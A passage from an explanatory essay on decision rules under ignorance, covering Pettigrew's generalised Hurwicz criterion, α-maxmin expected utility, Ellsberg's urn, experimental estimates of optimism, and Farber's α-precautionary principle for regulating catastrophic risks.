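The original rule is the special case where λ₁ = λ, λₙ = 1 − λ and all other weights are zero. The Laplace rule gives every outcome the weight 1/n. Each weight belongs to a place in the ranking rather than to a state, as it would in expected utility theory, so the same state can get different weights for different acts. Pettigrew takes the weights to express an attitude to risk, not a belief about how the world is likely to turn out.

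With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 on the best, middle and worst outcomes, the first seed scores 4.8 and the second 3.4. In the example with the hundredths, the act that yields 999.99 in the middle state now scores almost 200 higher than the other. If every weight is positive, raising any outcome raises the score, so the rule satisfies strong dominance.

Pettigrew derives the rule from axioms similar to Milnor's. The main addition is summation: if a ties with b, and c ties with d, then a + c ties with b + d, where adding two acts means adding their utilities state by state. The axiom covers only acts whose utilities put the states in the same order. Without this restriction, the axioms would allow only the Laplace rule. With three states, for example, symmetry makes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) equally good, and each ties with a sure λ₁. Adding all three gives (1, 1, 1) ~ a sure 3λ₁,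 so λ₁ = 1/3. Adding the first two gives (1, 1, 0) ~ a sure 2λ₁. But (1, 1, 0) scores λ₁ + λ₂, so λ₂ is also 1/3, and so is λ₃. Pettigrew's earlier blog post, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, omits this restriction, so its axioms are too strong for the rule they are meant to support.

The restriction also has a rationale. If one act does well exactly where another does badly, adding them cancels out some of the risk, so a chooser who cares about risk may value the sum differently from the parts.

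The generalised rule violates duplication invariance. With the same three weights, (2, 1, 1) scores 1.3 and (1, 2, 2) scores 1.5, although the acts tie when the last two states are merged. Pettigrew accepts this because an act with three cases has a second-best case that someone sensitive to risk might care about, and an act with two cases does not. This argument is persuasive when the extra case reflects a real difference that the coarser table left out, but less so when it comes from splitting a state by a fact irrelevant to the decision, such as whether there is life on Mars.

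The generalised rule is also closer to the Laplace rule than it looks. Suppose someone treats n states as equally likely and has an attitude to risk expressed by a function r that rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. They give the i-th best outcome the weight r(i/n) − r((i − 1)/n). With three states, any such function with r(1/3) = 0.3 and r(2/3) = 0.5 gives the weights 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and some r will produce any other set of positive weights. So for a fixed list of states, Pettigrew's rule with positive weights ranks acts exactly as someone with the matching attitude to risk would. Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, complains that Pettigrew's conditions do not separate the two approaches.

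Another of Schwarz's objections also applies to the original rule. Suppose that dollars measure utility. Someone prefers an option worth either $10,000 or $900,000 to one worth either −$10,000 or $1 million, to avoid risking a loss. The same person prefers an option worth either $8,000 or $20,000 to one worth either $10,000 or $12,000, because little can go wrong either way. The first preference requires λ below 1/6 and the second requires λ above 1/5, so no fixed weight fits both. A defender can say that the utility of losing $10,000 is lower than the dollar figure suggests. But if the dollar figures are the utilities, the example is a direct challenge to linearity.

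### Returning to the Laplace rule

If duplication invariance must be given up anyway, equal weights are worth considering. Maskin shows that only the Laplace rule satisfies strong dominance, ordering, symmetry, continuity, linearity and the condition that adding a state in which all acts have the same outcome does not affect the choice. Under a generalised rule with unequal weights, adding such a state therefore changes some choices, as it does under the Hurwicz rule.

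The Laplace rule still needs a privileged way of dividing up the states, or its advice is arbitrary. Gustafsson considers treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible act has different outcomes in them. The test must cover all possible acts, not just the available ones, because otherwise adding an act could change the division and so the ranking of the old acts, which would violate row adjunction. But for almost any way of splitting a state, someone could devise a bet that pays differently on the two parts, so Gustafsson concedes that the number of states would probably grow enormously.

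Giving equal probability to each distinct outcome of an act, instead of to each state, does not help. The acts (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) can each yield 1 or 2, so both have an expected utility of 1.5, and strong dominance fails again.

Schwarz thinks the division by possible acts would also give terrible advice. Suppose you have seen 1,000 ravens, all black. One bet pays £1 if the next raven is black, and another pays £1 if it is not. A raven could be many other colours, and some possible bet distinguishes each of these from the others. If there are ten possible colours and each counts as one state, the Laplace rule gives a probability of 9/10 that the next raven will not be black, so it recommends the second bet.

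A better division, which Schwarz adapts from the philosopher Roger White, gives two states equal probability only when the evidence is neutral between them. After 1,000 black ravens, the evidence is not neutral between black and white, so this version avoids the bad advice. But someone who follows it is no longer deciding under ignorance, because they work out what the evidence supports, form degrees of belief, and then maximise expected utility.

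### Can a chooser always assign probabilities?

Schwarz doubts that decisions under ignorance ever occur. People may not know the objective chance of an event, but they can still have a degree of confidence in it. On this view, the impossibility theorem helps explain why rational people always have such degrees of confidence, since there is no good way to decide without them.

Schwarz's main example is a discarded plastic bag in a park. Someone offers you a deal in which you pay a penny if the bag contains a red tetrahedron with the letters "R.H.S." written on it in green ink, and otherwise receive a million pounds. Maximin recommends rejecting the deal. The Hurwicz rule recommends accepting it unless λ is tiny, but it too gives a bad recommendation if the deal is changed slightly. Suppose the deal pays a million pounds if the tetrahedron is there and costs £100,000 if it is not. With λ =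 0.3 and utility proportional to money, the deal scores 230,000, against 0 for walking away, so the rule recommends accepting an almost certain loss of £100,000.

A defender of the rule can correctly reply that it does not apply here because this is not a case of ignorance. Everyone knows enough about litter to be confident that the tetrahedron is not there. But if people know that much about the contents of an unopened bag, they probably know something relevant about most of the decisions they face, and the rule would not apply to those either.

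Pettigrew describes a decision to which this concession does not apply. People need initial degrees of belief, known as priors, before they can revise them in response to evidence. Pettigrew treats adopting priors as a choice whose utility depends on how accurate the priors turn out to be. The chooser cannot maximise expected utility, because the calculation requires the probabilities they are still choosing. It is also not obvious that they should spread their confidence evenly. Pettigrew's six-year-old godson, who was following the 2020 American presidential election, knew little more than the names of three candidates. He could assign a probability of one third to each candidate's winning, or one half to Joe Biden's winning and one half to his losing.

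Schwarz objects that symmetry is a bad principle for choosing priors. If the first 17 birds a visitor sees on an island are green, the visitor should become more confident that the next one will be green too. Suppose birds can be only green or blue, and the visitor starts by giving every possible sequence of colours the same probability. Then 17 greens followed by a green is as probable as 17 greens followed by a blue, so the chance that the next bird is green stays at one half however many green birds the visitor has seen. Under Pettigrew's rule, sufficiently cautious people must start with such even priors. Bolder people may adopt priors that allow learning, but also priors on which 17 green birds make a blue one likely.

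This is a strong objection to the generalised rule and to any other rule that treats all states alike at this stage, including the original Hurwicz rule. It does not show that probabilities are available from the start. Schwarz holds that rationality itself requires more confidence in regular worlds than in irregular ones, but that requirement does not supply exact numbers. Even if Pettigrew is right, choosing priors is a special case. Pettigrew recommends ordinary expected utility for choices of belief once the priors are in place, so the argument gives a farmer little reason to use the generalised rule when choosing seed.

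For decisions like the farmer's, the best reply to Schwarz is that people who can assign probabilities can't always assign precise ones. Schwarz allows for probabilities that are vague or indeterminate. Suppose the farmer knows only that the probability of a drought is between 0.1 and 0.6. A drought-resistant seed that yields 5 tonnes in any weather has an expected yield of 5 tonnes. A seed that yields 10 tonnes normally but nothing in a drought has an expected yield of anywhere from 4 to 9 tonnes. Maximising expected utility does not settle which to plant, so the farmer again has to decide how much weight to give to the highest and lowest expected yields.

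## Partly known probabilities and catastrophic risk

The farmer who knows only a range for the probability of a drought can apply Hurwicz's idea to expected utilities instead of outcomes. Economists call this rule α-maxmin expected utility. The chooser starts with a set of probability distributions over the states, finds the highest and lowest expected utility that each act has across the set, and takes a weighted average of the two:

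V(a) = λ · maxₚ Eₚ[u(a)] + (1 − λ) · minₚ Eₚ[u(a)].

Here p ranges over the distributions in the set, and Eₚ[u(a)] is the expected utility of act a under p. The drought-resistant seed scores 5. The other seed, with an expected yield of 4 to 9 tonnes, scores 9λ + 4(1 − λ) = 4 + 5λ, so the farmer should plant it if λ is above 0.2.

If the set contains every possible distribution, V(a) is the ordinary Hurwicz score, because one distribution puts all the probability on the act's best state and another puts it all on the worst. If the set contains a single distribution, V(a) is the act's expected utility. In *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024) date this extension of Hurwicz's rule to the early 2000s.

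Even a little knowledge of the probabilities removes the strong dominance objection. The seeds yielding (0, 9, 10) and (0, 2, 10) tie under the Hurwicz rule. But if every distribution in the set gives an ordinary year a probability of at least 0.2, the first seed's expected yield is at least 1.4 tonnes higher under each distribution. Its highest and lowest expected yields are therefore both higher, so it ranks above the second seed for every value of λ.

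### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The economist Daniel Ellsberg used bets of this kind in 1961 to challenge Savage's theory of personal probabilities. Each bet below pays a prize with utility 1 if the ball drawn is one of the named colours, and nothing otherwise.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Score |
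|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2λ/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 + 2λ/3 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People usually prefer red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow. No single probability for black fits both choices, since the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second above 1/3. Under α-maxmin, the first preference requires 2λ/3 < 1/3 and the second 1/3 + 2λ/3 < 2/3. Both conditions hold exactly when λ is below 1/2. Someone with λ above 1/2 makes the opposite pair of choices.

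The second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize added for yellow, so the usual choices violate column linearity, the axiom about equal bonuses that the Hurwicz rule also violates. The legal scholar Daniel Farber defends such choices on practical grounds in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022), arguing that outside the laboratory, not knowing the probabilities is often a sign of not understanding the situation. For example, the urn might also contain green balls, or the prize might never arrive.

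*Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* (Fan, He and Wu, 2025) cites evidence that people seek out unknown odds when the event is unlikely or when they feel competent to judge it. Describing one person's choices may therefore require different values of λ for different kinds of bet.

They also point out that people who follow the rule may not carry out their own plans. For example, someone with λ = 1/4 wins if the ball is yellow and must otherwise bet on red or black. They first plan to bet on black, because winning on black or yellow scores 2/3 and winning on red or yellow only 1/2. If they then learn that the ball is not yellow, and update every distribution by Bayes's rule, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1 and that of black from 0 to 2/3. Red now scores 1/2 and black 1/6, so they switch to red.

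### Telling optimism apart from beliefs

So far the chooser has considered every mixture from 0 to 60 black balls. Suppose instead that they consider only probabilities of black from 1/3 − w to 1/3 + w. An act with utilities r, b and y for red, black and yellow then scores

(r + b + y)/3 − w(1 − 2λ)|b − y|.

Choices among bets on this urn therefore reveal the product w(1 − 2λ), but not w or λ separately. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that translates directly to the urn. A chooser with λ = 1/4 who thinks any number of black balls from 0 to 60 is possible ranks all such bets the same way as a complete pessimist, with λ = 0, who thinks only 15 to 45 are possible. Both value the bet on black at 1/6.

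The two choosers respond differently to new information. If both learn that the ball is not yellow, the first still values the bet on black at 1/6. For the second, the probability of black now ranges from 1/3 to 3/5, so the second values the bet at 1/3. The first would therefore give up the bet for a sure 1/4, while the second would keep it. Predicting how people respond to evidence therefore requires knowing w and λ separately.

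In *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004) propose a way to recover the set of probabilities from preferences. They call one act unambiguously better than another if mixing both with any third act never reverses the preference, and they show that a set of probabilities represents these rankings. On Ellsberg's urn, though, this method gives both choosers a range of 15 to 45 black balls and λ = 0. It classifies anyone who follows the rule and makes the usual choices as a complete pessimist, because it equates the width of the range with all of w(1 − 2λ).

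Bardier and colleagues get further by also using evidence about which comparisons a person feels confident making. In their model, someone confidently prefers one act to another only if both its highest and its lowest expected utilities are at least as high as the other's, and otherwise has no settled view. The pessimist confidently prefers a sure 0.6 to the bet on black, because for them the bet's expected utility is at most 1/2. The other chooser is unsure, because for them the bet's expected utility could be as high as 2/3. If a person leaves some comparisons open and their eventual choices follow α-maxmin, λ is unique. However, an observer needs to know when people lack conviction, and choices alone do not always show that.

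### Estimating λ person by person

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, ran an experiment structured much like the urn. Each of 154 people made 50 choices, dividing a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. One account had a known probability of 1/3. The other two had unknown probabilities adding up to 2/3. Prices varied randomly between rounds, and the experimenters paid each person for one randomly chosen round. A person with λ below 1/2 has a reason to hold equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts, because it then makes no difference which of them pays. One participant did so almost every time. For most participants, however, Ahn and colleagues could not reject ordinary expected utility.

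Dembo and colleagues reanalysed the data without assuming a particular shape for the utility function. For each person and each value of λ, they calculated how far they had to shrink the budgets before the choices became consistent with the rule. The median person's best-fitting λ was just under 1/2. Nearly everyone had a value above 0.35, and few had one above 0.55. Values near 0 and 1 fitted badly, which counts against both maximin and maximax as descriptions of behaviour.

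However, the rule fitted only 43 per cent of people better than a model in which all three accounts have a probability of 1/3 and only the probabilities of the payoffs matter. That model did better for 45 per cent, and the two tied for the rest.

The apparent moderation may also reflect the range of probabilities used in the analysis, which was 0 to 2/3 for each unknown probability. A person with λ = 0.4 on that range makes the same choices as a complete pessimist who considers only probabilities from 4/15 to 2/5. Dembo and colleagues also picked the value of λ closest to 1/2 when several values fitted a person equally well.

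### Farber's α-precautionary principle

Farber wants regulators to use α-maxmin for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate with confidence, such as runaway AI, climate tipping points and pandemics caused by new viruses. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, an excerpt from an article of 2011, calls this the α-precautionary principle. Officials would answer three questions:

1. What is the best outcome plausible enough to be worth considering?
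2. What is the worst outcome worth considering?
3. How optimistic or pessimistic should we be in balancing them?

Ordinary versions of the precautionary principle guard against the worst case. Farber's version also guards against missing the best case, so it recommends different policies for climate change and nanotechnology.

If governments do nothing about climate change, the best case is modest harm and the worst might be the end of civilisation. Farber considers an extremely optimistic official with λ = 0.99, a best case in which warming brings a benefit of $1 trillion, and a worst case in which it costs $1,000 trillion. The weighted loss is 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about $9 trillion, which would still justify a large investment in prevention. Farber bases the worst case on an estimate of $10¹⁶, but that is $10,000 trillion, which makes the weighted loss about $99 trillion.

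Nanotechnology has a much better best case, including new cancer treatments, cheaper renewable energy and universal access to clean water. Its dangers were poorly understood when Farber wrote, although some nanomaterials had damaged the lungs of mice and the brains of fish. Farber concludes that the principle would justify safety studies and limits on public exposure until more was known, but not holding back research and development.

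The climate calculation gives the value of eliminating the worst case, but most policies only make it less likely. If officials have no probabilities, such a policy doesn't change the worst outcome they must consider, so the reduced risk adds nothing to the policy's value under the Hurwicz criterion. Using ranges of probabilities solves this problem. Suppose a policy lowers the probability of a $1,000 trillion loss from somewhere between 0 and 10 per cent to somewhere between 0 and 5 per cent. The highest expected loss falls from $100 trillion to $50 trillion, so at λ = 1/2 the policy is worth $25 trillion.

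### Guidance for American regulators

Farber's proposal concerns Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's instructions to federal agencies on how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies may present a range of plausible scenarios when scientific uncertainty is too great to assign probabilities, along with any information about which scenario is most likely. Farber objects that the circular does not explain how to construct or use the scenarios.

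The 2022 paper proposes adapting language agencies already use for uncertainty in environmental impact statements and adding references to specific techniques, including α-maxmin. In the earlier article, Farber also suggests that the Office publish benchmark values for the weight and review any agency that departs from them.

The Office replaced the 2003 circular with a new version in November 2023. In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed it to revoke that version and reinstate the old one, which brought back the text Farber had criticised.

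### How much depends on the scenarios

Suppose an agency is choosing between a cautious policy, with outcomes ranging from −10 to 20, and a permissive one, with outcomes ranging from −1,000 to 100. The cautious policy scores −10 + 30λ and the permissive one −1,000 + 1,100λ. The permissive policy scores higher if λ is above 990/1,070, or about 0.93.

In general, the threshold is W/(W + B), where W is the amount by which the cautious policy's worst case is better and B is the amount by which the permissive policy's best case is better. Adding a more extreme scenario for the permissive policy changes the threshold a great deal.

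| Permissive policy's range | W | B | Permissive policy wins if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 to 100 | 990 | 80 | 0.93 |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 990 | 980 | 0.50 |
| −10,000 to 100 | 9,990 | 80 | 0.99 |
| −10,000 to 1,000 | 9,990 | 980 | 0.91 |

The choice of scenarios can thus matter as much as λ. Almost everyone in the portfolio experiment had an estimated λ between 0.35 and 0.55. If those values also applied to public policy, nearly all the participants would choose the cautious policy in three of the four rows, and they would disagree only in the second.

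This makes it important to decide how far-fetched a scenario can be and still count. Farber's test is whether it is "plausible enough to be worth considering", but that is itself a rough judgement of probability, which the method was supposed to avoid. The problem is worst for catastrophes, because there is little data on rare events to help judge where the plausible cases end. Farber suggests stopping at some plausible worst case and giving it extra weight to make up for the even worse ones left out. But then λ no longer measures only optimism, and two officials with the same attitude could set it differently because they chose different worst cases.

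A cap on the probability of the extreme scenario works better. Suppose the agency accepts that a loss of 10,000 is possible but is confident that its probability is at most 1 per cent. The permissive policy's lowest expected utility is then 0.01 × (−10,000) + 0.99 × (−1,000) = −1,090, and the threshold rises only from 0.925 to 0.931. The agency has to defend the 1 per cent, but a dispute about that number is easier to settle with evidence than a dispute about whether to include a scenario at all.

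### Who may set λ for the public

A person choosing seed can use their own degree of optimism, but an official choosing for millions of people has no equally obvious degree to use, because those people differ in their optimism and some are not yet born.

Farber replies that someone has to make this judgement anyway, and that elected or appointed officials should make it openly instead of leaving it hidden in experts' models. Legislators and journalists can understand the three questions and challenge the answers. Farber also hopes that evidence about how people handle unknown odds might narrow the acceptable values of λ.

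The case for openness is good, but the appeal to evidence is weaker. Experiments can't always separate λ from the range of probabilities people have in mind, and how people treat small sums in a laboratory may not predict how much danger they would accept for their grandchildren. Publishing results for a range of λ, as in the table, at least shows when disagreement about λ affects the decision.

Minimax regret, which limits how far a policy can fall short of the best one available, has no such parameter. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) applies it to a planner who does not know which of six climate models is right, or which of seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 per cent a year, to use for future costs. The paper compares doing nothing with 42 policies, each the best for one combination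 of model and rate. Under all nine sets of assumptions about costs and damages, the rule selects a policy designed for a discount rate of 2 per cent. The selected policy keeps peak warming below 2 °C in seven of the nine.

DeCanio and colleagues give two main reasons for preferring minimax regret. It avoids the extreme conservatism of planning only for the worst case, and it may help people with incompatible values agree, because it limits how bad the policy can look from anyone's point of view. The first is a reason to reject maximin, but the Hurwicz rule with a moderate λ also avoids extreme conservatism. The second is a stronger objection to the Hurwicz rule, because a public that cannot agree on a discount rate is unlikely to agree on λ.

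But minimax regret is no less sensitive to the choice of scenarios. Suppose there are two states, and both of the agency's policies do best in the first and worst in the second. The permissive policy's largest regret is W and the cautious policy's is B, so minimax regret picks the permissive policy when B is larger than W, just as the Hurwicz rule does at λ = 1/2. In the second row of the table, the cautious policy wins narrowly, with a largest regret of 980 against 990, and a slightly better best case for the permissive policy would reverse the result.

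### Giving up the best case

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended strong precautions against catastrophes of unknown probability, and Farber notes that Sunstein's later work endorses maximin for some of them. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it requires giving up little. Otherwise, eliminating the worst case may also eliminate the chance of "miracles". For example, removing every possible danger from AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and strict rules against genetically modified food could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition.

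In one of Sunstein's examples, a new technology would bring annual net benefits of between −$10 million and $2 billion compared with a ban. Maximin favours the ban. Sunstein would allow the technology if a loss of $10 million is tolerable, and the Hurwicz rule also favours it for any λ above about 0.005. Both approaches compare each option's possible gains and losses, but Sunstein does not fix a weight in advance and holds that no simple rule can replace judgement in the hardest cases.

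Another of Sunstein's arguments applies to the Hurwicz rule. A society may face many potential catastrophes of unknown probability as well as other serious hazards that it knows are likely. Under maximin, it might spend everything on the catastrophes and have nothing left for a hazard with a 90 per cent chance of occurring. The Hurwicz rule reduces this problem but does not remove it. A hazard of unknown probability that causes either no loss or a loss of L scores −(1 − λ)L, the same as if its probability were known to be 1 − λ. At λ = 1/2, every such catastrophe therefore counts as if it had a 50 per cent chance of happening.

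Sunstein thinks regulators rarely know so little and can usually put some bounds on the probability. If they know that a catastrophe's probability is between 1 and 5 per cent, α-maxmin with λ = 1/2 treats it as 3 per cent. This leaves far more money for the hazards that are likely to occur.
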